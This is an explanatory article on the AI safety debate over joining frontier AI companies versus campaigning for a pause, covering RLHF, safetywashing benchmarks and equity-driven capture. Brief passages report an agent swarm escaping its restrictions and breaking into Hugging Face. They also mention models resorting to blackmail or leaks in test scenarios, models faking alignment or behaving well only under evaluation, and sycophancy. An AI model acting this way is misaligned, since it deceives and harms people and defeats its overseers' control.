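# Working inside AI companies or pushing for a pause: the dispute over strategy in AI safety

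## The two strategies and how they came apart

AI safety is a field of research and advocacy whose members try to keep artificial intelligence from doing large-scale harm. Many of them think advanced systems could cause a catastrophe, even human extinction, but they disagree about where people with this concern should work. Some join the companies that build the most capable systems, or take money from them, to make the systems safer and influence the companies' decisions. Others stay out and press for development to slow down or stop. Many of these campaigners also say that the people who joined are speeding up dangerous development and making it look respectable.

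For about a decade, this dispute stayed mostly within a small community. It became public in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned with a warning that AI could cause human extinction. His post drew more than 170 million views, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*. Within days, the heads of several AI companies were calling for slower progress.

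### What frontier developers and their safety staff do

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable general AI models. They start with pretraining, the largest stage, in which a model learns to predict text and other data. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens behaviour that scored well. Staff then test the model, restrict some of its uses and sell access to it, and the income helps pay for a more capable successor.

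Capabilities research is work that makes AI systems able to do more, whatever its effect on safety. Some of the people who resigned in 2026 had done different kinds of it. Coxon had spent three years on pretraining research at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *To slow down or not?* in The Straits Times. Robert O'Callahan, whose departure from Google Zvi Mowshowitz mentions in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, worked on a team designing chips to make AI faster and cheaper.

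Safety research is work to make AI systems do what people intend, to detect when they do not, or to limit the harm. Its best-known branch is alignment, getting a system's goals and behaviour to match what its developers and users intend. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap lists alignment beside three other areas: security (preventing theft or sabotage of the models), safeguards (preventing dangerous use) and policy (giving governments a workable way to manage the risks). Mrinank Sharma led a safeguards research team at Anthropic until early 2026. Landymore reported in *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter* that Sharma had studied why models flatter their users, developed defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism and written an early "safety case", a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use.

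Safety research differs from capabilities research mainly in its purpose, and one technique can serve both. In Constitutional AI, a model criticises and revises its own answers using a written list of principles. Anthropic developed the method to make models better behaved. But *Core Views on AI Safety*, the company's early statement of strategy, also describes it as a first sign of AI speeding up AI research, because it reduces the need for human feedback.

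Most of the current alarm is about that kind of speed-up carried much further, through recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI systems build more capable successors, which build the next ones. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%. According to the Center for AI Safety, he thinks the risk from current models is low and worries about recursive self-improvement. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has also written about losing control of such systems, and says OpenAI pursues recursive self-improvement because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier.

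### What people mean by a pause

A pause is a halt to training or deploying more capable models, but people who argue about one often mean different things. In a unilateral pause, one company stops regardless of what its rivals do. In a conditional pause, a company promises to stop if the others stop too. An enforced pause binds every developer by law or treaty.

All three have advocates. Protesters outside Anthropic's San Francisco office in March 2026 asked company heads for a conditional pause, meaning a commitment to stop if everyone else did, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. Senator Bernie Sanders called in September for an immediate halt until scientists had set clear safety rules, and for a treaty with China, as Texas Public Radio reported in *The AI safety debate is confusing*. People who call for unilateral stopping usually also call for staff to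 resign, a position the blogger Scott Alexander labels SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness".

The distinctions matter because objections to one proposal don't apply equally to another. The objection that rivals would carry on is serious when a company proposes to stop alone. It has little force against a treaty that binds those rivals, where the hard part is getting the treaty and checking that everyone obeys it.

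Since the summer of 2026, much of the discussion has shifted to a milder term, "pacing", which means slowing the growth of capabilities through waiting periods or agreed limits, without a full halt. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes pacing as giving companies adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators time to confirm that they have done so, while training continues.

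### "If it's going to happen anyway"

Google acquired DeepMind in 2014, four years after its founding. That same year, the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which introduced a wide readership to the idea that people might lose control of a machine smarter than they are. In May 2015 Sam Altman, then at the startup investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk about whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI. Altman thought it almost certainly could not, and that if AI was going to be developed anyway, someone other than Google should do it first. OpenAI began as a nonprofit later that year. The email exchange became public in Musk's lawsuit against Altman, and Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces it.

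Altman argued that nobody can stop the technology and that it matters who builds it. His reasoning also depends on an unstated assumption that adding another builder does not itself make matters much worse. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, seems to have hoped to avoid that harm by entering as a neutral party. In the *OpenAI Email Archives*, he writes of shifting the conversation towards "humanity winning rather than any particular group or company". By September 2017, the founders, who already distrusted Google, had come to distrust one another too. Ilya Sutskever, writing also for Brockman, told Musk that they shared his fear of an AI dictatorship under DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, but that the structure Musk wanted would allow Musk to become a dictator himself.

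In 2021 the argument led to a second company, Anthropic. Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI over safety and started it with nine other former employees, according to Quartz in *OpenAI staffers who are supposed to make sure AI doesn't go rogue*. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gives the fullest statement of what they hoped for. In it, Dario Amodei says that the size of the risk depends on choices by the people who build AI, so a company that built it carefully could lower the risk from the whole industry. Rivals could copy its published safety methods, and they would have to match its good practices or lose talented recruits to it. He calls this the "race to the top", but concedes that it works better for the company in the lead and that being in the lead speeds up the field.

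People close to the movement saw this problem early. A commenter on a web forum used by many safety researchers, responding to *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, recalled an employee's assurance that Anthropic meant to stay near the front without leading, to avoid speeding up the race. The commenter doubted that the company was doing this, and thought that OpenAI and Anthropic, the two developers with a reputation for caution, were accelerating each other. Andy Matuschak, in notes on *Anthropic - Core Views on AI Safety*, objected that the company had said nothing about the incentives of its founders, funders and staff, all of which favoured going faster.

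### The inside game, and the people who gave up on it

People in the field call working at developers or in government the "inside game". Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits this approach with transparency rules in the Biden administration's executive order of October 2023, testing requirements in the European Union's AI Act of 2024, and Britain's AI Security Institute, which hired experts away from leading companies to test models. Within companies, safety researchers won significant computing power for alignment work. The Trump administration later rescinded the executive order, and the EU moved to weaken and delay parts of its act.

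Many in the field deliberately avoided public attention because they feared it would set off the race they hoped to prevent. Transformer grants that this fear had some basis, since Bostrom's bestseller helped inspire OpenAI.

The first big break with the quiet approach came on 22 March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on threats to humanity's survival, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It called on all AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public, verifiable and joint, and if the companies could not arrange it quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. The request was narrower than many took it to be. A few days later, the institute explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that other AI research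 could continue and existing products could stay on the market.

The letter eventually gathered 31,810 signatures, including those of Musk and two of the most respected scientists in the field, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The Decoder counted three DeepMind researchers among the early signers, but no frontier developer paused.

Amodei still thinks refusing was right. In his September essay he asks what anyone would have done with the extra time, since the models of 2023 were too weak to show the behaviour that alignment researchers needed to study. He compares experimenting on them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a fair point about laboratory work, but it answers only part of the letter. The signatories also wanted the months for shared safety protocols, independent audits, regulators with expertise in AI, and tracking of large pools of computing power,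 none of which required a more capable model. Three years later, employees of the frontier companies were asking governments to start building similar tools.

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in Utrecht two months after the letter. The group campaigns for a halt to training the most powerful general systems until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. By May 2024 it was organising protests in thirteen countries, and marchers in San Francisco used their signs to tell OpenAI's staff to quit. More radical groups followed, including Stop AI, formed in California in 2024, whose members blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices. The Future of Life Institute itself went from requesting a six-month pause to making an open-ended demand. Its 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing AI far beyond human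 ability until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The statement has more than 134,000 signatures.

Street protests have grown from a very low base. A PauseAI demonstration in London in the summer of 2025 drew a few dozen people. A joint march in February 2026 drew about 300, as Transformer reported in *'Scream if you want to move slower!'*, and another in November drew hundreds, according to Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*. Volunteer sign-ups rose faster, doubling to about 100 a week after the summer's security incidents and reaching 681 in the week of Coxon's resignation, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*. The movement's range of allies may matter more than its size. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, the page for a "Freeze AI Now" walkout planned for 20 October, listed a nurses'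 union, a climate movement and a consumer-rights group among the organisers' partners. None of these groups began as an AI safety organisation.

### The argument of autumn 2026

In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's software agents being tested inside the company escaped their restrictions and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Soon afterwards 1,224 employees of frontier developers published a letter, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. They wrote that competition kept any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to pace automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter.

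Coxon went further when he resigned, saying that neither of his former employers was acting responsibly. On 12 September Amodei published his call to slow the growth of capabilities. He said he had changed his mind because AI had begun to accelerate its own development and because a more capable swarm with the same disposition as the one in July could do catastrophic damage. He proposed that companies admit outside assessors, called embedded evaluators, and give them nearly the same access as employees. He also proposed that developers in democracies coordinate on standards and speed, and that governments seek agreements with China. Altman and Musk said they agreed, and Satya Nadella of Microsoft welcomed the idea.

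According to The Straits Times, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg stopped short of supporting a coordinated slowdown, and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia saw no need for new laws. The paper also reports that President Trump called the safety fears a "hoax" and said that the US must not lose to China. David Sacks, who advises Trump on technology, told the companies that the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence was to agree not to build it. Pause campaigners agree with Sacks on little else, but they have long said something similar.

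The company heads still did not support a pause. In November Amodei proposed legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, but in the same essay he called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were the danger of authoritarian states developing advanced AI first, the benefits of AI, and his belief that safe development is possible. He added that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be developed safely. So by the end of 2026 the leaders of the best-known developers and the protesters marching past their offices agreed that the present speed was dangerous, but still disagreed about whether a halt was the right remedy and what a company owes the world while its rivals keep going.

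### Who stands where

The dispute is about the choice made by people on company safety teams. The field also includes independent research groups such as METR, which measures what AI systems can do and investigated the Hugging Face attack. Amodei names METR as the sort of organisation that could supply embedded evaluators. Much of the philanthropic money comes through Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. The funder has roots in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and it has close ties to Anthropic. Texas Public Radio notes that its founder, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei.

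The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, is older than any of the companies. It became known for mathematical work on how to make advanced AI safe, but its leaders now put much of their effort into persuading the public and governments that nobody should build superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and in autumn 2026 Soares was briefing members of Congress. Mowshowitz quotes Soares's account of a meeting with one representative at which about six members came in with urgent questions.

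PauseAI does the public campaigning, and its American director, Holly Elmore, is probably the bluntest critic of the inside strategy. "You don't get to be serious about safety and work at Anthropic," she says in Shapira's *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom "Enablers" Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*.

Many people fit neither side neatly, because where people work is a poor guide to whether they want a pause. The 1,224 letter-writers earn their salaries from the AI race and want governments to be able to slow it. Some company staff would readily accept an enforced pause but think it would be pointless for their own employer to stop alone. PauseAI's British director, Joseph Miller, is himself an AI safety researcher. The direct-action group Pull the Plug, which disrupts industry events in London, has an anonymous backer who works in the AI industry. Alexander doesn't work for an AI company and supports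 a global pause, his "Plan A". But he opposes the demand that careful companies stop unilaterally, because he wants them in a strong position if no pause comes, his "Plan C".

### The claim in dispute

Campaigners sometimes object to company jobs on purely moral grounds. Mowshowitz, in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, holds that building something that might kill everyone is wrong in itself, so anyone who does it needs an exceptionally good reason. Someone could accept this and still think that a particular safety team does more good than harm. Evidence can test the objection about consequences, which is that safety work inside a frontier developer may raise the risk it aims to lower, compared with the same people working elsewhere.

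Amodei makes the opposite claim in the same form when he says that Anthropic can reduce overall risk relative to a world without it. Nobody can observe either of those alternative worlds, so the argument has to go through the particular ways in which the harm might come about. Critics describe four:

1. Faster products: a technique that makes a model more reliable also makes it easier to sell, and the proceeds help to pay for a more capable one.
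2. Altered judgement: pay, colleagues and contracts can change what researchers believe about their employer's work, or what they are prepared to say about it.
3. Redirected research: companies influence what outside researchers study by choosing whom to fund and who gets access to their models.
4. A justification for racing: once staff believe that their company is the most careful, keeping it ahead starts to look like a safety measure in its own right.

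Shaya Zarkesh, who led an infrastructure team for Anthropic's researchers and left in the summer of 2026, describes from experience both altered judgement and the justification for racing. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026), Zarkesh writes that faith in Anthropic's good intentions made compromises on safety easier to defend. It also gave the company a reason to think badly of its competitors, since a kinder view of them would have weakened its case for moving fast. Zarkesh saw the full extent of this motivated reasoning only after leaving. This is one person's recollection, but Zarkesh also credits Anthropic with real sacrifices, including delaying its next frontier pretraining run and moving a substantial number of capabilities researchers to safety.

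The four routes can operate separately. A researcher with clear judgement might still invent something that speeds up the next product, and a safety team whose work had no commercial use could still serve as the company's reason for staying ahead. Altered judgement differs from the other three because a changed opinion harms nobody directly. It matters because the people best placed to notice that their work is contributing to a race would be less likely to notice it or say so.

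## How safety research can speed up AI development

A model that ignores instructions, insults customers or explains how to make a nerve agent is hard to sell, and a cautious company may refuse to release it. Safety researchers work on these faults. When they fix one, the company can offer a better product, or offer it sooner. Customers pay for it, investors put in more money, and rivals who see the market growing spend more too. Companies spend the money on chips, data and researchers, so more capable models arrive earlier than they would have, and researchers have less time to solve the remaining safety problems.

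The harm depends on each of those steps. A safety method may have no commercial use, or another company may have been about to find it. Investors may have been ready to invest anyway. And the earlier arrival of advanced AI matters only if people would have used the extra time well.

### The feedback method behind chatbots

Both sides argue most about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which began as alignment research and became a standard part of making a chatbot. A model that has only been pretrained is good at continuing text, but it may respond to a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the internet. RLHF makes it more likely to give answers that people want.

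People first compare two answers to the same request and choose the better one. Engineers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices by giving each answer a score, $r$. In the usual formulation, the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

If two answers have equal scores, there is a 50% chance that a human judge will prefer either one, and a one-point lead raises the chance for the higher-scoring answer to about 73%. In the last stage, the original model goes through reinforcement learning, and the reward model scores its answers because there are too many for human judges to read.

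Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) appealed to safety researchers because nobody can write down a formula for what people want, though people often recognise a good answer when they see one. Paul Christiano, who worked on the method at OpenAI from 2017 until the start of 2021, explained his reasons in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He never expected the basic method to be enough, because people can't reliably judge actions whose consequences they don't understand, and a model might behave well under evaluation and turn on its overseers later. But the more ambitious schemes he had in mind, such as having AI systems debate in front of a human judge, also need models that can learn from scarce and costly human judgements. Before 2017, most of the machine-learning researchers he spoke to thought this was impractical. He wanted to prove them wrong so that more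 people would work on the harder problems.

Christiano's first experiments went better than he had expected. Dario Amodei, then his manager, had persuaded him to collect feedback from real people instead of simulating it. Another OpenAI team applied the method to language models, and by the time Christiano left, colleagues were putting it into products. In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free chatbot trained partly with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the same method. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January, and readers soon quoted that figure in the comments on Christiano's essay.

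### The dispute over net harm

Christiano published the essay that same January in response to people who thought RLHF had done more harm than good. He argued that RLHF had little effect on companies' income at the time, since they could get most of the benefit by training a model to imitate good sample answers. He also argued that if RLHF later became valuable, someone would have developed it for profit. He expected safety researchers to speed up AI development only slightly, because they were few and weren't trying to speed it up.

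Christiano also doubted that withholding the method would have gained useful time. He thought the public would have underrated the models for longer, and investment would then have surged once people realized what the models could do. He expects most of the valuable safety research to happen when systems are close to dangerous, so he thought slowing early progress would be a bad trade if it made later progress faster.

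In a note he added later, he guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models might place him among the hundred people who had done most to speed up AI, though not among the first ten. He guessed that it had sped up progress over those years by a few tenths of one percent and brought powerful AI closer by a matter of days. The two guesses are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days.

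Oliver Habryka, who runs the web forum LessWrong, found this hard to believe so soon after ChatGPT's release. He called RLHF nearly the only difference between ChatGPT and the older GPT-3. He estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for capabilities research as an extra $10 billion of investment, by raising OpenAI's valuation and starting an arms race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano attributed most of ChatGPT's impact to the chat window, the easy access and the public's ignorance of how good the models already were. He thought a chatbot trained on good sample dialogues instead would have caused much the same stir.

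Two comparisons offer evidence on this, but both have flaws. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate the answers that reviewers rated highest, then used reinforcement learning with a reward model for its successor. Christiano had seen side-by-side tests in which the successor was only modestly better. But other commenters noted that the two models might also differ in their pretraining data, and the older model had already learned from human ratings. Habryka's best evidence was Sydney, the erratic chatbot that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in February 2023. He believed Microsoft had used the next best technique and ended up with an "economically unviable" product, but he was relying on another forum member's guess about how Microsoft had trained it.

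When Habryka and Christiano compared figures, they disagreed less than it had seemed. Habryka put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, which makes $10 billion an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano accepted this estimate and thought an increase of that size would bring human-level AI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted a single year. He estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed human-level AI by one to four weeks. Habryka thought each dollar of the new money would speed up AI three to five times as much as the average dollar invested, because more of it would go directly into building general systems. He also saw a small chance that the release had changed the race far more than that.

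These are all guesses about the release of ChatGPT, which RLHF can only partly explain, and Christiano had a stake in the answer. His claim that the method hardly mattered commercially looks weaker now that reinforcement learning is a regular stage in training frontier models, though he also predicted that this would happen with or without safety researchers.

One commenter argued that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, the safety researchers had achieved nothing, and if not, they had done harm. Christiano rejected both conclusions, replying that doing something earlier matters even if someone else would eventually have done it, and that a harmful side effect may still be smaller than the benefit. His logic seems right to me, but it means the dispute depends on how large the benefits and harms were.

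### When a safety score rises with capability

RLHF is a single method. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, looked for the overlap between safety and capability across the whole field, using benchmarks, the standard tests by which researchers compare models. They gave each model a capability score in three steps:

1. They collected the results of 26 chat models on a dozen tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and put the tests on a common scale.
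2. They used principal component analysis to find the single weighted combination of tests along which the models differed most. It accounted for about 71% of the variation.
3. They took each model's position along that line as its capability score, and checked how closely the ranking of models by capability matched their ranking on each safety benchmark.

A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and a negative correlation means more capable models tend to be less safe on that test. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues treated anything under 40% as low.

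| What a high score means | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Gives answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Recognises everyday moral considerations | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoids common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Answers hard science questions, as used in research on supervising AI | GPQA | 77.7% |
| Resists prompts that people wrote to defeat its safeguards | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
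| Avoids stereotypes when a question is ambiguous | BBQ Ambiguous | −37.3% |
| Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues found that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined correlated highly with capability. They warned that this allows "safetywashing", or passing off gains in capability as progress on safety. For example, a company could train a larger model, find that it scored higher on TruthfulQA and announce that it was safer.

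The result for MT-Bench fits the critics' account of RLHF, because people prefer answers from more capable models. But the study shows that more capable models score higher on many safety tests, not that work on those tests makes models more capable. It more directly suggests that a researcher who improves one of these scores may be wasting effort on a problem that the next, larger model would have solved anyway. Ren and colleagues advise safety researchers to choose problems that persist or get worse as models grow.

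Later work supports the general pattern but gives reason to distrust individual figures. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) examined R-Judge, a benchmark that asks a model to decide whether recorded sessions of AI agents are unsafe. Across 20 models, the headline score had a correlation of 0.76 with a test of general knowledge. The correlation was 0.16 when they counted only how often a model correctly cleared harmless sessions, though it had been 0.85 in their first nine models. The headline score was also easy to game, since answering "unsafe" every time would have beaten five of 21 real models.

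Wang and colleagues also found that, among models released in 2024 and 2025, the more capable ones completed more retail tasks but were more likely to resort to blackmail or leaks in fictional scenarios. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives a simple reason why more capable models might do worse on some tests. GPT-5 could help someone design a weapon, while GPT-2 knew too little to do so.

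Research can speed up AI development even if its correlation with capabilities is low. Teaching a model to refuse requests about bioweapons adds nothing to its abilities, but it may be the final step a company must complete before it can release the model.

### Problems that hold up a release

*Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), by Wei Dai, who has written about AI risk for many years, centres on how safety research can speed up AI development. A problem is "legible" if company leaders and policymakers can understand it well enough that they are unlikely to allow a release before it is solved. An "illegible" problem is obscure, hard to follow or in a common blind spot, so they may well allow a release anyway.

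Suppose a system has one visible problem and one hidden one. Solving the visible problem removes the obstacle to release, so the system is released with the hidden problem unsolved. Dai concludes that work on highly visible problems does little to prevent a catastrophe and may do harm in the same way as capabilities research, by leaving less time to solve the rest. Dai considers making a hidden problem visible almost as good as solving it, because leaders will then wait for a solution. The idea came to Dai after the news that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith was joining Anthropic to work on alignment. Dai had long wanted more philosophers in the field and was puzzled to feel disappointed.

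Dai's examples of visible problems include a model that helps terrorists build bioweapons and one that says it wants to cause human extinction. Hidden problems are harder to illustrate because most readers will dismiss a problem they can't see. A later list, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (2025), includes the difficulty of winning an AI race while keeping to safety constraints, and the likelihood that advanced technology will favour attackers over defenders.

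Dai acknowledges one answer from Christiano's defence of RLHF, which is that researchers may need to solve a visible problem, such as making present models behave, before they have the skills to tackle a hidden one, such as supervising systems smarter than themselves. But Dai asks whether there are even less visible problems that would be safer to work on.

Several readers disputed the assumption that leaders will delay a release until visible safety problems are solved. One noted that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with Elon Musk's company xAI about a week after its chatbot Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". If companies release unsafe products anyway, solving a visible problem makes the product safer without bringing the release forward. Dai replied that the argument still holds for any problems that do delay a release.

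That reply narrows the claim considerably. Safety work hastens a release mainly at a careful company, which holds a model back until its safety team is satisfied, because a reckless company would release the model anyway. Dai's warning therefore applies most strongly to the companies that safety researchers would most like to join. It applies less to staff who use their position to show colleagues a problem they had missed, as Dai hoped Carlsmith would do at Anthropic.

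### What the companies produce

Remmelt Ellen, a critic of the AI companies, made a broader case against technical safety jobs at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* (2024). Ellen argues that methods for inspecting and aligning models also help engineers turn them into products, and that research into dangerous capabilities can give colleagues ideas for building them. In Ellen's view, managers under competitive pressure can also move safety staff to other work, and a visible safety effort helps a company recruit idealists and win over politicians. Ellen's more basic objection is that safety researchers can't catch up while engineers keep making models more complex and connecting them to more of the outside world.

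80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice and lists jobs at these companies, disagreed. A staff member replied to Ellen that such a job could be the best step for some readers, even in a role outside safety. In its published advice, 80,000 Hours also says that the boundary between safety and capabilities research is very blurred, and that people have a poor record of predicting which work will help safety. Ellen was astonished to see this offered as a reason for taking the jobs. If people can't predict which work helps safety, they also can't be confident that a safety team's work will.

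Another reader argued that if a worried researcher turns the job down, a less worried one will take it. The company would still get its publicity and its products, but with fewer people inside who care about the danger. Ellen replied that this treats the choice as one person's decision. If career advisers and the wider community stopped endorsing these jobs, the refusal would be collective, and the public would see that people who understand the risk don't condone the work. Neither had figures for how easily companies replace safety researchers. If replacement is easy, though, one person taking the job makes little difference, whether good or bad.

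Joe Rogero of MIRI took a harder line in June 2025, when he wrote that he always advises software engineers against working at a frontier developer. He argues that these companies mainly produce research that makes AI more capable, and that most of their safety work either helps them keep scaling up their models or gives them an excuse to, while leaving the hard problems of alignment unsolved. His first example is RLHF, which made chatbots marketable. Scalable oversight, the attempt to supervise systems too advanced for people to check unaided, depends, he says, on building AI as good as human researchers before anyone has solved alignment. Engineers can use tests for dangerous abilities as training targets, and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, could show them how to make models more efficient.

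The first example happened, but the one about interpretability is only a possibility, and Rogero doesn't estimate how much any of the four has sped up AI development. He also credits Anthropic and DeepMind with landmark research, including work on models that pretend to share their trainers' goals. Some safety research needs frontier models, as Amodei argued in defending the refusal to pause in 2023. Rogero still wants that work done elsewhere, and he recommends independent groups and policy organisations. He also doubts that insiders could sound the alarm effectively.

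Readers asked Rogero how companies would align their systems if no one on staff knew how. He answered that if outsiders produced a complete manual, the companies' ordinary engineers could probably follow it. That may be true, but no such manual exists, and only someone who understands an incomplete method well can adapt it to a new model. Another reader thought it would be an extraordinary achievement for one person to raise the chance of success from 20% to 20.01%. Rogero thinks an extra researcher is unlikely to improve the odds by much, and that the companies aren't on course to succeed at all.

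### How much good a team would have to do

A simple calculation shows what the two sides would need to know. Suppose a safety team brings dangerous systems forward by $d$ days, each day of delay would have lowered the risk of catastrophe by $v$ percentage points, and the team's own work lowers that risk by $b$ points. The team does net good if

$$b > d \times v$$

If a team's safety research speeds up AI development by 5 days, and each lost day adds 0.01 percentage points of risk, the research must cut the risk by more than 0.05 points to reduce it overall. That is 1/200 of the total risk for someone who puts it at 10%. If the speed-up were four weeks, the top of Christiano's range for the effect of ChatGPT's release, the threshold would rise to 0.28 points.

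These inputs are only illustrative, and the second is generous to the critics. At 0.01 points a day, a year's delay would lower the risk by 3.65 points, more than a third of a 10% total. If a day's delay lowers the risk by only a tenth as much, the team's work would need to reduce it by just 0.005 points. On Christiano's view that an early slowdown leads to a later rush, some days of delay may not lower the risk at all, so any reduction from the team's work would be enough.

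The value of a day of delay also depends on how people would use it. If delay helps only by giving safety researchers more time to work, and each day of the whole field's work lowers the risk by $v$, then a team that does a fraction $f$ of the field's useful work for a year lowers the risk by $365 \times f \times v$. Losing five days of delay raises the risk by $5 \times v$, so the team does net good if $f$ is more than 5/365, or about 1.4%. If delay also gives governments time to act, the team has to contribute more. Dai's argument affects how much of a team's work counts as useful, since a large team that works only on problems the company had to solve before release might contribute almost nothing to the remaining problems.

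Nobody has measured how much safety research has sped up AI development, how much risk a day of delay removes, or how much risk any safety team has removed. The estimates of the speed-up are guesses by people who took part in the work or opposed it, and they concern RLHF and ChatGPT, which are probably extreme cases. It is also unclear how soon someone else would have made the same advance, which affects both the harm and the benefit. The speed-up is the easiest of these to estimate better, and company staff are best placed to do it because they can see which safety methods went into a product, whether those methods brought its release forward, and what it earned.

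## How pay, colleagues and contracts can change a researcher's judgement

When company researchers estimate how much their safety work has sped up AI development, they are judging themselves and the employer that pays them, and some critics think they can no longer do that fairly. The general term for this problem is capture, which is when people who should be checking an industry come to share or serve its interests.

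Elmore (2025), PauseAI's American director, argues in *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted* that anyone who joins a frontier developer hoping to influence it is deluded and should quit. She thinks one recruit has no hope of changing a company of a thousand people that has investors to satisfy and rivals to beat, and writes that "the influence goes entirely the other way."

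In 2016 she wanted safety-minded people inside OpenAI, because a few of them could still shape the culture of a small company. She changed her mind around the release of ChatGPT, when the companies had a valuable product and an obvious race to win. She worries most about silence, arguing that people who work at a developer, hope to work at one or have friends there stop speaking out about the danger.

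"Corrupted" could cover at least four processes. Staff who own part of a company may start to hope that it grows. They may adopt their colleagues' outlook. They may keep their own opinion but sign a contract that stops them from voicing it. Even if nobody's opinion changes, the staff may end up friendlier to the company than the wider field is, because the company's strongest opponents never apply or soon leave.

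### What staff own

Technology companies pay people partly in equity, meaning shares or rights to shares. An option is a right to buy a share later at a fixed price, so it becomes more valuable as the market price rises above that price. A restricted stock unit is a promise of a share later. Employees earn both gradually, which is called vesting, and those who leave early lose the part that hasn't vested. Often nothing vests until an employee has stayed for a minimum period, called the "cliff". At Anthropic the cliff was six months, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*, and Coxon resigned two months before reaching it.

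Unvested shares give employees a reason to stay, and once the shares vest, those who keep them have a reason to want the price to rise, even after they leave. Coxon still owned a stake in OpenAI. He called it "blood money" and then promised to donate its value to AI safety organisations (The Standard, 2026).

The sums became public when Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Its shares sold at $83 and closed the first day at $97.17, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). At the closing price, The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) puts the company's value at about $1.3 trillion, or $1.8 trillion on a "fully diluted" basis, which also counts shares promised but not yet issued. Nine days after the listing, Nolan (2026) reported in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that the value had fallen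 towards $1 trillion.

IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026) describes what staff could gain from their stock options, using Anthropic's filing with the US stock-market regulator. On 30 June the outstanding options were worth $98.2 billion more than it would cost to exercise them, and a little over half of that had vested. The average exercise price was $2.89. Someone with 100,000 options at that price would have gained about $8 million before tax at the offer price. If the share price then fell by a tenth, that gain would shrink by $830,000.

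The options average roughly $18.5 million for each of the 5,300 people Anthropic employed in September. That average may be misleading, because Anthropic has not disclosed how much each person holds, and founders, early recruits and former employees may own a large share.

Getting rid of the conflict of interest is slow and expensive for an employee. In April 2026 Anthropic arranged for some current and former staff to sell shares at $25.91. A researcher who sold then, to have no stake in the company's growth, gave up more than two-thirds of what the shares fetched in November. After the listing, eligible staff could transfer up to 10% of their holdings on the first trading day and another 35% once the company had published its annual results, according to IBTimes UK. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that many of them could not sell or give away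 most of their shares until the spring.

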